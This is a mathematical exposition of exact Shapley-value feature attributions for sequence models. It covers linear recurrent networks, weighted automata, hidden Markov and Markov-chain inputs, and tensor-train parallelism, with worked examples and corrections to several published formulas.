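In *Feature Importance for Time Series Data*, Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022) derived closed-form Shapley attributions for several classical forecasting models. An autoregressive model predicts the next value of a series as a weighted sum of its last $W$ values. The attribution of a past value is its coefficient times the difference between that value and the one that replaces it when it is masked, because the marginal contribution is again the same for every coalition. Villani and colleagues point out that KernelSHAP assumes independent features, while successive values of a time series are usually correlated.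 This correlation does not affect the interventional Shapley values of a linear model.

Their formula for moving-average models needs a correction. These models forecast from their own past errors, and the derivation replaces each error with the change between two successive observations. The error is actually the observation minus its forecast. With one lag, coefficient $\gamma$ and mean zero, the forecast is

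$$\hat y_t = \gamma\,(y_{t-1} - \hat y_{t-1}),$$

which is a first-order linear recurrent network with $A = -\gamma$ and $B = \gamma$. For $\gamma = 0.5$, the weights on past observations are 0.5, −0.25, 0.125 and so on. The substitution used by Villani and colleagues gives 0.5 and −0.5, and nothing further back. The model still has a closed form, but with different coefficients.

### Symbols and embeddings

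If the sequence consists of words or other symbols, the network first looks up a fixed vector $e(s)$, called an embedding, for each symbol $s$. The output is linear in the embeddings, so the attribution of the symbol at step $t$ is

$$\phi_t = c^\top A^{n-t} B\,\Bigl(e(s_t) - \sum_{s} P(s_t = s)\, e(s)\Bigr).$$

The sum is the average embedding at that position. It usually isn't the embedding of any symbol, but this causes no error. An embedding's individual coordinates rarely have meaning on their own, so it makes sense to treat the whole symbol as one player.

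### Computing all attributions backwards

Calculating every power of $A$ takes on the order of $nd^3$ steps. A backward recursion avoids this by multiplying a vector by $A^\top$ once per step:

$$g_n = c, \qquad g_{t-1} = A^\top g_t, \qquad \phi_t = g_t^\top B\,(x_t - \mu_t)$$

This takes on the order of $nd^2$ multiplications, plus $ndp$ for the products with the inputs if each $x_t$ has $p$ numbers. For a state of 100 numbers and a sequence of 1,000 steps, the recursion needs about 10 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the matrix powers.

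The vector $g_t$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the state $h_t$, which backpropagation computes during training. Multiplying the gradient for each input by that input's difference from its mean therefore gives exact Shapley values. The weights do not depend on the inputs and depend on $t$ only through $n-t$, so one backward pass for the longest sequence gives the weights for every shorter one.

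If the network makes a prediction after every step, the same weights give the attributions for every prediction. Villani and colleagues measure the importance of an event by adding up its attributions over all the predictions it contributes to. In the scalar example, the first input contributes 4, 2 and 1 to the three outputs, for a total of 7. If the sequence continued indefinitely, the total would approach 8. In general, the limit is $c^\top(I-A)^{-1}B(x_t-\mu_t)$, provided the influence of past inputs fades.

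### How attributions fade with distance

The eigenvalues of $A$ determine how fast this happens. Orvieto and colleagues use the fact that almost every matrix can be written as $A = P\Lambda P^{-1}$, where $\Lambda$ is diagonal and contains the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$. The powers of $A$ are then $P\Lambda^kP^{-1}$. With one input number per step, the weight on an input $k$ steps before the end is

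$$c^\top A^k B = \sum_{j=1}^{d} a_j \lambda_j^k,$$

where the coefficients $a_j$ depend on $B$, $c$ and $P$ but not on $k$. Each term shrinks by the same factor at every step.

| Size of eigenvalue | Steps until the term halves | Steps until 1% remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 458 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 4,603 |

A negative eigenvalue makes its term change sign at every step, and a pair of complex eigenvalues produces oscillation. If an eigenvalue is larger than 1 in magnitude, its term grows with distance, and the earliest inputs can dominate a long sequence. Orvieto and colleagues choose a parameterisation that keeps the magnitudes below 1. *Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models* (Rickenbach, Trisovic and colleagues, 2025) found that well-performing models trained on tasks requiring long memory had many eigenvalues near 1. An orthogonal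 matrix, whose eigenvalues all have magnitude 1, preserves the length of early inputs' contributions to the state. *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks* analyses how well linear recurrent networks with such matrices can store a signal.

The most recent inputs don't always have the largest attributions. Rickenbach and colleagues write that in recurrent models with a constant matrix, the gain from a past input stays constant or decreases exponentially. This holds for each eigenvalue's term, but terms with opposite signs can cancel at short distances. With eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, $B = (1, 1)$ and $c = (1, -1)$, the weight is $0.9^k - 0.5^k$. The last input has a weight of 0, the one before it has 0.4, and the weight peaks at 0.604 three steps before the last input. The state can also grow before it decays if the eigenvectors of $A$ are not orthogonal, an effect that *Transient amplification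 in balanced neural networks* (2020) studies in models of the brain.

### The initial state

A nonzero initial state adds $c^\top A^n h_0$ to the output. If $h_0$ is the same for every sequence, this term is part of every coalition's value and cancels, so the initial state needs no attribution.

However, if a program splits a long sequence into pieces and passes the state from one piece to the next, the state at the start of each later piece summarises earlier inputs. Leaving it out of the explanation would hide their effect. We can treat this state as an additional player with attribution $c^\top A^n(h_0 - \mathbb{E}[h_0])$. Suppose we explain only the last two steps of the scalar example and start from the state 4. The state's attribution is $0.25 \times 4 = 1$, which is what the first input received before. In general, the state's attribution equals the sum of the attributions of all the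 inputs that went into the state.

### Steps, features or cells as players

When each step has several features, the players can be the time steps, the features over the whole sequence, or single cells (one feature at one step). Suppose the scalar network also takes a second feature with twice the input weight, so $B = (1, 2)$. The first feature is again (4, 2, 1), the second is (2, −1, 1), and both have mean zero.

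| Step | First feature | Second feature | Whole step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Whole sequence | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The last column gives the Shapley values with steps as players, and the bottom row gives those with features as players. Both are sums of cell attributions, because a group of cells changes the output by the same amount whatever else is in the coalition. The choice of players therefore affects only how detailed the explanation is. For instance, step 2 as a whole gets zero because the attributions of its two cells cancel.

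Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) prove in *groupShapley* that a group's Shapley value equals the sum of its members' values if the model is additive across groups and the groups are independent. Independence is needed because they use conditional Shapley values. For example, suppose a linear model outputs one of its input features, and two other inputs are exact copies of that feature. Each of the three gets a third of the credit as a separate player, but if two of them form a group, the group gets half of the credit instead of the two thirds its members got separately.

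In a nonlinear network, a group's attribution can differ from the sum of its cells' attributions, even when all inputs are independent. Suppose a network outputs 1 if three input cells are all 1, and 0 otherwise. Two of the cells are in the first step and one is in the second, and the baseline is zero everywhere. When all three cells are 1, each gets 1/3, so the first step's cells add up to 2/3. If the steps are the players, each step gets 1/2, because the output is 1 only when both steps are present.

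This difference requires interactions among at least three cells, because a pairwise interaction between two groups splits equally whether the players are cells or groups. In simulations with ten Gaussian features, Jullum and colleagues accordingly found that adding products of two features from different groups to a linear model did not increase the difference. But they report a large difference for independent features in a model with nonlinear pairwise terms. The exact difference must be zero there too, so theirs probably comes from sampling error, since they estimated each expectation from 1,000 random draws.

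Much work on explaining time series concerns the choice of players. Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, argue that using cells or single time steps as players breaks up patterns that involve several variables over an interval. Their players are groups of variables that depend on each other, taken over segments of time whose boundaries fall where the data distribution changes. In tests on human activity, power systems, medical signals and financial data, masking inputs in the order given by their method affected predictions more than masking them in the orders given by competing methods. For a first-order linear network, the attribution of any such segment is the sum of its cells' attributions.

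Some evaluations need a value for every time point even when the players are segments. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) recommends dividing a segment's value equally among its points, because giving each point the full value would inflate the total. This convention does not recover the points' own Shapley values. In the scalar network, a segment covering the first two steps, with inputs (4, 0), has an attribution of 1. Equal division gives each point 0.5, while the exact values are 1 and 0.

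Computing conditional values for the unrolled network raises the same difficulties as computing them for linear regression with correlated features. When the inputs form a Markov chain, the earlier polynomial-time method applies, with $c^\top A^{n-t}B$ as the weight on step $t$. For other forecasting models, the software package *shapr* (2025) has a function that estimates conditional values. In a simple autoregressive model, these values attribute the forecast to the past observations.

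### TimeSHAP and sampling

TimeSHAP, a program published by Feedzai, estimates attributions for recurrent networks without using their internal structure. It takes the model, the sequence to explain and a background instance that provides values for missing entries, so the results are baseline Shapley values, with steps, features or cells as players. TimeSHAP extends KernelSHAP, which runs the model on sampled coalitions and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs.

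This regression fits a linear network perfectly, so without regularisation it gives exact attributions once there are about as many suitable coalitions as players. Each coalition still requires a run over the whole sequence, so for 1,000 time steps the procedure takes roughly 1,000 times as long as one backward pass. Villani and colleagues also report that on long sequences the normalising coefficient in KernelSHAP's weights can underflow, becoming too small for the computer to represent. With 1,000 players, the smallest weight is about $10^{-302}$, close to the limit of about $10^{-308}$ for ordinary double-precision numbers.

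TimeSHAP can reduce the number of players by combining older steps into one block if the block's attribution is below a chosen tolerance. In the scalar network, if no input exceeds $M$ in magnitude, the inputs ten or more steps from the end together contribute at most $2M \times 0.5^{10}$, or about $0.002M$, so combining them loses almost nothing. But when the influence of older inputs fades more slowly, a small total can result from large positive and negative attributions that cancel, and a single block would hide them.

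These savings matter for nonlinear networks, where the exact calculation is usually impractical. In power-system forecasting, Kim and Park's method ran 3.38 times as fast as TimeSHAP on average, although it also estimates Shapley values by sampling orders of the players. *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes guaranteed bounds on a feature's contribution over many coalitions at once, then splits the coalitions into smaller groups until the bounds are tight. For a linear model, the upper and lower bounds are equal in the first iteration.

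### Stacked linear layers

A second linear recurrent layer can read the states of the first. If the layers have matrices $A_1, B_1$ and $A_2, B_2$, the second computes $h^{(2)}_t = A_2h^{(2)}_{t-1} + B_2h^{(1)}_t$. Substituting the first layer's update gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} h^{(1)}_t \\ h^{(2)}_t \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} A_1 & 0 \\ B_2A_1 & A_2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} h^{(1)}_{t-1} \\ h^{(2)}_{t-1} \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} B_1 \\ B_2B_1 \end{pmatrix} x_t.$$

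The two layers are equivalent to one first-order linear network with a larger state, whose eigenvalues are those of $A_1$ and $A_2$ together, so the attribution formula and the backward recursion apply without change. For example, two copies of the scalar layer have weights of $(k+1)\,0.5^k$ at distance $k$. For the inputs (4, 2, 1), the output is 6 and the attributions are 3, 2 and 1. Any number of linear layers can be merged this way. Orvieto and colleagues place nonlinear blocks between the linear layers of their deep networks, which prevents this merging but also makes the attribution formula invalid.

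The effect of an input in a linear network cannot depend on the other inputs, no matter how many layers the network has. Suppose a first-order linear network scores the sentiment of a text. Replacing an average word with "not" just before the last word changes the score by the same amount whether the last word is "good" or "bad". For "not" to reverse the meaning of the next word, it would have to change how the network processes that word.

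## Recurrent networks whose inputs multiply the state

In a second-order linear recurrent network, the current input selects the matrix that multiplies the previous state. If each symbol $\sigma$ has its own $d \times d$ matrix $A_\sigma$, the network computes

$$h_t = A_{x_t} h_{t-1}, \qquad y = c^\top h_n = c^\top A_{x_n} \cdots A_{x_1} h_0.$$

Such a network can make "not" reverse the next word. Let the state hold a running score and a sign, starting at $h_0 = (0, 1)$, and let the output be the score:

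$$A_{\text{good}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_{\text{bad}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_{\text{not}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

"Good" adds the sign to the score, "bad" subtracts it, and "not" flips the sign. The baseline is a neutral word, whose matrix is the identity, which gives the following Shapley values.

| Text | Output | "not" | "good" or "bad" |
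|---|---|---|---|
| not good | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| not bad | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| good not | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The attribution of "not" now depends on the word after it. In "not good", the word "good" contributes 1 if "not" is absent and −1 if "not" is present, so its average contribution is zero even though the output depends on it.

First-order networks are a special case. If we append a constant 1 to the state, the update $Ah_{t-1} + Bx_t$ becomes multiplication by a single matrix that contains the input:

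$$\begin{pmatrix} h_t \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} A & Bx_t \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} h_{t-1} \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

### Weighted automata

Automata theorists call this model a weighted automaton and draw it as a graph with $d$ states, where the entry of $A_\sigma$ in row $j$ and column $k$ is the weight of moving from state $k$ to state $j$ on reading $\sigma$. A path's score is the product of its weights, including a start and an end weight, and the automaton's output is the sum of the scores of all paths. A sequence of length $n$ can have $d^{\,n+1}$ paths, but multiplying the state vector by one matrix at a time computes the sum in about $nd^2$ steps.

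Rabusseau, Li and Precup proved in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2018) that weighted automata and second-order linear recurrent networks are equivalent on sequences of symbols. At each step, the network takes a vector $x_t$ and multiplies its state by the matrix $\sum_k x_{t,k}A_k$. If $x_t$ is one-hot (one entry is 1 and the rest are 0), the sum reduces to a single $A_k$, and the network performs the same multiplications as the automaton. Every weighted automaton with $d$ states is therefore a second-order linear network with $d$ units, and the converse holds on one-hot inputs. *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* (2020) restates the result and links both models to tensor networks.

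The network is called linear because no activation function follows the multiplication. Its output is multilinear, meaning linear in each input when the others stay fixed, but it is not linear in the whole sequence.

### Why there is no one-line formula

For baseline Shapley values, a missing step uses the matrix of the reference symbol. For interventional values with independent steps, it uses the average matrix $\bar A_t = \sum_\sigma P(x_t = \sigma)\,A_\sigma$, because the expected product of independent matrices is the product of their expectations. Write $\bar A_t$ for the replacement matrix in both cases. When step $i$ joins a coalition $S$, the output changes by

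$$c^\top M_n \cdots M_{i+1}\,(A_{x_i} - \bar A_i)\,M_{i-1} \cdots M_1 h_0,$$

where $M_t$ is $A_{x_t}$ if step $t$ is in $S$ and $\bar A_t$ if it is not. In a first-order network the other inputs cancel from this difference, but here they multiply it, so each coalition can give a different contribution. All $n$ steps can interact at once, so Hu and Wang's method for interactions of bounded order doesn't help either.

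### An exact method for independent steps

Van den Broeck and colleagues' equivalence already shows that the problem is tractable when the steps are independent, because the expected prediction is then $c^\top \bar A_n \cdots \bar A_1 h_0$. A short derivation gives a faster method without the automata constructions used in the published proofs.

It starts from the earlier fact that the Shapley value of step $i$ is the average over all $z$ from 0 to 1 of $D_i(z)$, the expected effect of revealing step $i$ when each other step is already known with probability $z$. The game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced this representation, which is called the multilinear extension. In a second-order linear network, a step that is known with probability $z$ contributes the mixture

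$$M_t(z) = (1-z)\,\bar A_t + z\,A_{x_t}.$$

The coin flips for different steps are independent, so the expected product is again the product of the expectations:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 c^\top M_n(z) \cdots M_{i+1}(z)\,(A_{x_i} - \bar A_i)\,M_{i-1}(z) \cdots M_1(z)\,h_0 \, dz$$

In "not good", for example, the integrand is $1 - 2z$ for "good" and $-2z$ for "not". These integrate to 0 and −1, as in the table.

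Each of the $n - 1$ mixtures is linear in $z$, so the integrand is a polynomial of degree at most $n - 1$. Gauss–Legendre quadrature replaces an integral with a weighted sum of the integrand's values at $m$ chosen points, called nodes. It is exact for polynomials of degree up to $2m - 1$, so $m = \lceil n/2 \rceil$ nodes are enough to compute the exact Shapley value.

One forward and one backward pass per node are enough for all the steps:

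$$u_0 = h_0, \quad u_t = M_t(z)\,u_{t-1}, \qquad g_n = c, \quad g_{t-1} = M_t(z)^\top g_t$$

$$D_t(z) = g_t^\top (A_{x_t} - \bar A_t)\,u_{t-1}$$

Once the average matrices are available, each pass takes on the order of $nd^2$ multiplications, so all $n$ attributions together take on the order of $n^2d^2$. With 1,000 steps and a state of 100 numbers, this is about 20 billion multiplications. That is feasible, but the interactions make the calculation roughly 2,000 times as long as for a first-order network of the same size, which needs about 10 million.

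The nodes are irrational, so a computer obtains the result only up to rounding error. Complexity theory requires exact arithmetic, which is easy to achieve by using any $n$ rational points instead, because the values there determine the polynomial and its integral.

With baseline values, the polynomial's degree grows only with the number of steps that differ from the reference. Comparing two 1,000-word texts that differ in ten words therefore takes five nodes, and the other 990 words get attributions of zero.

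### A worked example

Let the state be a single number that starts at 1, and let three inputs multiply it by 2, 3 and 2. The output is 12. If the baseline factor is 1 at every step, the mixtures are $1+z$, $1+2z$ and $1+z$, and the attributions are

$$\phi_1 = \int_0^1 (1+2z)(1+z)\,dz = \tfrac{19}{6}, \qquad \phi_2 = \int_0^1 2\,(1+z)^2\,dz = \tfrac{14}{3}, \qquad \phi_3 = \tfrac{19}{6}.$$

They add up to 11, which is 12 − 1. Three steps need two nodes, at $z = \tfrac12 \pm \tfrac{\sqrt3}{6}$, with equal weights.

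| Node | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z = 0.2113$ | 1.723 | 2.935 | 1.723 |
| $z = 0.7887$ | 4.610 | 6.399 | 4.610 |
| Average | 3.167 | 4.667 | 3.167 |

The definition gives the same result for the second step. The step contributes 2 if it comes first in the order, 4 if one other step is already known and 8 if both are. Each case occurs in a third of the orders, so the average is 14/3.

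When the state is a single positive number, we could also explain the logarithm of the output. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the attributions would be $\log 2$, $\log 3$ and $\log 2$, with no integral. This doesn't extend to larger states, because the logarithm of $c^\top h_n$ is not a sum of one term per step. That is a limitation for automata that output the probability of a text, because the integral gives attributions only for the probability itself. Users usually prefer log-probabilities, since the probabilities shrink exponentially with length.

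### Vectors and their entries

The method also works when the inputs are vectors. Because the matrix is linear in the input, the average matrix is the matrix of the mean vector, $\bar A_t = \sum_k \mu_{t,k}A_k$. So if the steps are independent, the interventional values are baseline values with the mean of each step as the reference, as in linear regression.

We can also treat each entry of each vector as a separate player. The mixtures stay the same, and the attribution of entry $k$ at step $t$ is

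$$\phi_{t,k} = (x_{t,k} - \mu_{t,k}) \int_0^1 g_t(z)^\top A_k\, u_{t-1}(z)\,dz.$$

The attributions of a step's entries sum exactly to the step's attribution, even when three or more steps interact, because entries of the same step are added together and never multiply each other. Entries of different steps multiply each other, so summing one feature's attributions over the sequence does not generally give the Shapley value it would have if whole features were the players.

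### Inputs from a hidden Markov model

If the steps depend on each other, the average of a product is no longer the product of the averages. For inputs from a hidden Markov model, we can still calculate the average of the product by tracking the hidden state together with the network's state.

Suppose a hidden Markov model has $p$ hidden states with initial probabilities $\pi$. Let the entry of $B_\sigma$ in row $j$ and column $k$ be the probability that the model, when in state $k$, emits $\sigma$ and moves to state $j$. The probability of a sequence $z$ is then $\mathbf 1^\top B_{z_n} \cdots B_{z_1}\pi$, so a hidden Markov model is a weighted automaton.

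The expected output requires multiplying each sequence's probability by the network's output and adding up the products. The Kronecker product $B \otimes A$ makes this possible. It replaces every entry $b$ of $B$ with the block $bA$ and satisfies

$$(B \otimes A)(B' \otimes A') = BB' \otimes AA'.$$

Two chains of matrices thus combine into one chain of larger matrices, whose output is the product of the two outputs. We can then sum over the symbols one step at a time. A missing step has the matrix $N$ and a known step the matrix $K_t$:

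$$N = \sum_\sigma B_\sigma \otimes A_\sigma, \qquad K_t = \Bigl(\sum_\sigma B_\sigma\Bigr) \otimes A_{x_t}$$

The hidden state of the Markov model moves on in the same way at every step, but the network reads the emitted symbol at a missing step and $x_t$ at a known step. The integral applies with the mixture $(1-z)N + zK_t$, the start vector $\pi \otimes h_0$ and the end vector $\mathbf 1 \otimes c$. The combined state has $dp$ entries, so computing all attributions takes on the order of $n^2d^2p^2$ operations once $N$ is available.

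For example, suppose the symbols $a$ and $b$ multiply the state by 3 and 1, and a sequence of two symbols is either $aa$ or $bb$, with equal probability. The hidden Markov model has one hidden state for each case and never leaves it. This gives $N = \mathrm{diag}(3, 1)$ and $K = \mathrm{diag}(3, 3)$, so the mixture is $\mathrm{diag}(3, 1+2z)$. For the input $aa$, each attribution is

$$\int_0^1 \tfrac12 \cdot 2\,(1+2z)\,dz = 2.$$

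The two attributions add up to 4, because the output is 9 and the mean output is $(9+1)/2 = 5$. If the symbols were independent with the same frequencies, the mean output would be 4 and each would be 2.5.

### The published proof

Marzouk and colleagues proved that baseline and interventional Shapley values of weighted automata can be computed in polynomial time when the inputs follow a hidden Markov model. Their proof expresses the whole Shapley formula as a series of operations on automata, without using an integral.

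A pattern represents a coalition as a copy of the input with the placeholder # at every missing position. For the input 0011, the coalition of the first and third symbols is 0#1#. The *swap* operator adds step $i$ to the coalition by restoring the original symbol at position $i$. The *do* operator fills each placeholder with the symbol at the same position in another sequence, so filling 0#1# from 1100 gives 0110. The interventional value of a coalition is the expected output after filling its pattern from a random sequence.

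Their automata can read several sequences in parallel and have one matrix for each combination of symbols. Multiplying the outputs of two automata gives the output of a third, whose matrices are Kronecker products of the first two. The projection operation also multiplies two outputs, but then sums over all possible values of one of the sequences. That sum has exponentially many terms, but it factors into a sum over single symbols at each position:

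$$\sum_{w}\, \prod_{t} \bigl(A_{w_t} \otimes T_{w_t,u_t}\bigr) = \prod_{t}\, \sum_{\sigma} \bigl(A_\sigma \otimes T_{\sigma,u_t}\bigr)$$

Marzouk and colleagues apply these operations in the following order.

1. Build one automaton that checks whether a sequence is the result of filling a given pattern from a given random sequence, and another that makes the same check after restoring symbol $i$.
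2. Project the model onto each of them and subtract. The result gives the effect of revealing symbol $i$ for every pattern and every random sequence.
3. Project the hidden Markov model onto this difference, which averages over the random sequences.
4. Project onto the result an automaton that assigns each pattern its Shapley weight, which averages over the coalitions.

The last automaton has to count placeholders, because the Shapley weight depends on the size of the coalition. Marzouk and colleagues build a separate counter for each possible size, for a total on the order of $n^3$ states. The sizes they report imply on the order of $n^9d^2p^2$ steps per attribution, times the number of symbols, if the matrices are stored in full. For sequences shorter than about 40 symbols, enumerating all the coalitions would be faster. They say they did not optimise their algorithms and that some of the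 polynomial factors may be improved. For instance, one counter would be enough, because an automaton can give each count its own end weight. The integral needs no counter, because it replaces coalitions of each fixed size with independent coin flips.

For baseline values, the hidden Markov model is replaced with one that always generates the reference sequence. The theorem also covers data sets, because hidden Markov models can reproduce them, but averaging the baseline values over the rows is simpler in that case.

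The theorem extends to global attributions, but the signed global interventional values of all the steps add up to zero, so they cannot measure how much the model uses its inputs overall. A similar cancellation occurs in linear models.

### Conditional values for Markov chains

Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions*, proved that conditional Shapley values are tractable for weighted automata when the inputs form a Markov chain.

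Their proof first groups coalitions by size. For each size, it computes the average value of a coalition and the average value after hiding symbol $i$ as well. The Shapley value is a weighted sum of the differences:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac1m\, \underset{|S| = m}{\mathrm{avg}}\, \bigl[v(S) - v(S \setminus \{i\})\bigr]$$

The paper's formula divides by the number of missing symbols instead of the number of known ones, $m$, and omits the coalition of all the symbols. For two symbols, it gives only one of the Shapley value's two terms, half of $v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$. Correcting the formula does not affect the theorem, because the algorithm can compute the averages for every coalition size.

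The next step applies Bayes' rule. For a pattern $q$, the probability of a sequence $z$ given that it matches $q$ is

$$P(z \mid q) = \frac{P(z)\,\mathbf 1[z \text{ matches } q]}{P(q)}.$$

Automata for the two factors in the numerator are easy to build. The denominator is harder, because the reciprocal of an automaton's output is not in general the output of another automaton.

The Markov property solves this problem. For the pattern $a\#a\#b$, the third symbol makes the first irrelevant to the fifth, so

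$$P(q) = P(x_1 = a)\,P(x_3 = a \mid x_1 = a)\,P(x_5 = b \mid x_3 = a).$$

Because the reciprocal of a product is the product of the reciprocals, an automaton can compute $1/P(q)$ from left to right if its state records the current position, the position of the last known symbol and that symbol. The number of such states is polynomial in the sequence length and alphabet size. Multiplying the chain's transition matrices gives the probability across a gap. Marzouk and de la Higuera assume that all probabilities in the chain are positive, which rules out division by zero. Product and projection operations then complete the calculation.

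The integral again gives a more direct algorithm. In a Markov chain, the missing symbols in different gaps are independent given the known ones. Let $G(a,b)$ be the expected product of the matrices strictly between two known positions $a$ and $b$, given the symbols there. If the known positions are $s_1 < \dots < s_m$, then

$$v(S) = c^\top G(s_m, n+1)\,A_{x_{s_m}} \cdots G(s_1, s_2)\,A_{x_{s_1}}\,G(0, s_1)\,h_0,$$

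where positions $0$ and $n+1$ stand for the two ends of the sequence and carry no information. There are only about $n^2/2$ gaps. For each node $z$, forward and backward passes over the gaps give the expected output $E$ and, for every $i$, the expected output $E_i$ when step $i$ is certainly known. Since step $i$ is otherwise known with probability $z$, the effect of revealing it is $(E_i - E)/(1-z)$. All attributions take on the order of $n^3d^2$ steps once the matrices $G(a,b)$ are available, which is a factor of $n$ more than for independent inputs.

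Marzouk and de la Higuera extend their theorem to decision trees and to disjoint DNFs, which are logical formulas that join clauses with "or", where no two clauses can be true at once. A clause over five variables that requires $x_2$ to be true and $x_3$ and $x_4$ to be false is written as the pattern #100#, where # matches either value. A small automaton can recognise each pattern, and because the clauses never overlap, the sum of the automata computes the whole formula. The extension requires the features to have a fixed order, and each feature may depend on earlier ones only through the one immediately before it.

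They also state that the construction extends easily to chains of low order, in which each symbol depends on the last few. This seems too optimistic. For example, in a chain of order 2, each even position could copy the previous even position, and each odd position could be a noisy reading of the symbol just before it. If only odd positions are known, the even positions act as a hidden state, and every earlier reading helps to predict the next one, so remembering the last two known symbols is not enough.

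### What a hidden state changes

In a Markov chain, the most recent known symbol summarises everything before it, but in a hidden Markov model the earlier symbols can still matter. Suppose the hidden state is a fair bit that never changes, and each symbol equals that bit with probability 3/4. The probabilities for the next symbol then depend on all the known symbols, not just the most recent one.

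| Known symbols | Probability that the hidden bit is 1 | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The probability of a pattern is now a sum over the hidden states,

$$P(q) = \sum_y P(y) \prod_{j \text{ known}} P(x_j \mid y),$$

and the reciprocal of a sum does not factor. If each position has its own noise level, every coalition can give a different denominator. Interventional values avoid the difficulty because they never condition on the known symbols, so they need only sums and products.

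Marzouk and colleagues list computing conditional Shapley values of weighted automata as #P-hard when the inputs follow a hidden Markov model. They derive this from Van den Broeck and colleagues' hardness result for decision trees with naive Bayes inputs. The result carries over because a naive Bayes distribution is a hidden Markov model whose hidden state never changes, and a decision tree can be converted into a weighted automaton in polynomial time.

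The problem is hard even for automata with only two states. The earlier vertex-cover argument used a model that outputs a single binary feature. If that feature comes first in the sequence, the matrices

$$A_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

with $h_0 = (1, 0)$ and $c = (0, 1)$ store the first symbol and ignore the rest. The model could hardly be simpler, so the difficulty comes entirely from the distribution.

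For any one coalition, though, the conditional value is a ratio of two matrix products, each of which takes time proportional to the length of the sequence. Only the exact average over all coalitions is hard to compute. Sampling random orders and computing each $v(S)$ exactly gives estimates whose typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples.

### Automata as stand-ins for neural networks

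Few practitioners train weighted automata as their main model, but researchers have proposed extracting them from neural networks and explaining the automaton in place of the network. Marzouk and de la Higuera cite several such papers and observe that all of them assume, without a formal argument, that automata are more transparent than neural networks. Their theorem supplies one possible argument, since exact attributions are tractable for the automaton and generally intractable for the network.

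Spectral learning, one way to extract an automaton, uses a table with a row for every prefix $u$ and a column for every suffix $v$. Each entry is the model's output on the combined sequence $uv$. According to a theorem that Rabusseau and colleagues use, the rank of this table equals the number of states in the smallest weighted automaton that computes the same function. For example, a model that outputs the length $k$ of its input has a table of rank 2, so two states are enough. If the model outputs $1/(k+1)$ instead, the table has infinite rank, so no finite automaton matches the model on sequences of every length. In practice, one fills in part of the table by running the network, approximates it with a low-rank table, and computes the automaton's matrices from the factors.

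Unless P = NP, every fast method for extracting automata from recurrent networks with ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero) must produce an automaton that differs from the network in some cases. Marzouk and colleagues prove that computing interventional Shapley values for these networks is NP-hard, even if the inputs are independent. They also prove that the same values can be computed in polynomial time for automata. If every such network could be converted into an equivalent automaton in polynomial time, an NP-hard problem could be solved in polynomial time.

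How much this matters depends on the size and location of the differences. Let $f$ be the network and $g$ the automaton. By additivity, the error in the attributions is the Shapley value of the difference $f - g$. If the two outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every sequence, each coalition's value differs by at most $\varepsilon$, each marginal contribution by at most $2\varepsilon$, and so each attribution by at most

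$$|\phi_i(f) - \phi_i(g)| \le 2\varepsilon.$$

This guarantee is weak for long sequences. If a total change of 1 is divided among 1,000 steps, the average attribution is 0.001. Even if the automaton's output is within 0.01 of the network's on every input, a single attribution could be off by 0.02, twenty times the average. Computing the automaton's attributions exactly doesn't reduce this error.

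The bound also requires the network and the automaton to agree on every sequence that the value function creates. Baseline and interventional values mix symbols from different sequences, but tests of an extracted automaton may cover only realistic ones. Suppose the only sequences that occur are 00 and 11, the network outputs the first symbol, and the automaton outputs the second. The two agree on all real data, but at 11, with 00 as the baseline, the network's attributions are 1 and 0 and the automaton's are 0 and 1. Tests should therefore compare the two models on the mixed sequences that the attribution method will use.

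Conditional values avoid this problem because they depend only on sequences that can occur. In the example, each symbol gets an attribution of 1/4 in both models if 00 and 11 are equally likely. But exact conditional values for an automaton can be computed in polynomial time only for some input distributions, such as Markov chains. Replacing the network with an automaton does not make them tractable for hidden Markov inputs.

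## Parallel computation with tensor trains

The exact method for second-order linear networks processes a sequence one step at a time, so extra processors do little to speed it up on long sequences. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) wrote the network as a tensor train and proved that, with enough parallel processors, the time to compute interventional Shapley values grows only as the square of a logarithm.

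### Tensors and contraction

A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of indices, so a vector is a tensor with one index and a matrix is a tensor with two. The scores that the "not good" network gives to all three-word texts form a tensor with three indices. With four words to choose from ("good", "bad", "not" and a neutral word), this table has $4^3 = 64$ entries. The table for 20-word texts has about 1.1 trillion entries.

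Contraction joins two tensors at a shared index by multiplying the entries that agree on that index and summing the products over all its values. For two matrices, this is matrix multiplication, $(AB)_{ik} = \sum_j A_{ij}B_{jk}$. Contracting an index with a vector removes the index. A vector with a single 1 and 0 elsewhere selects one value of the index, while a vector of probabilities averages over all the values.

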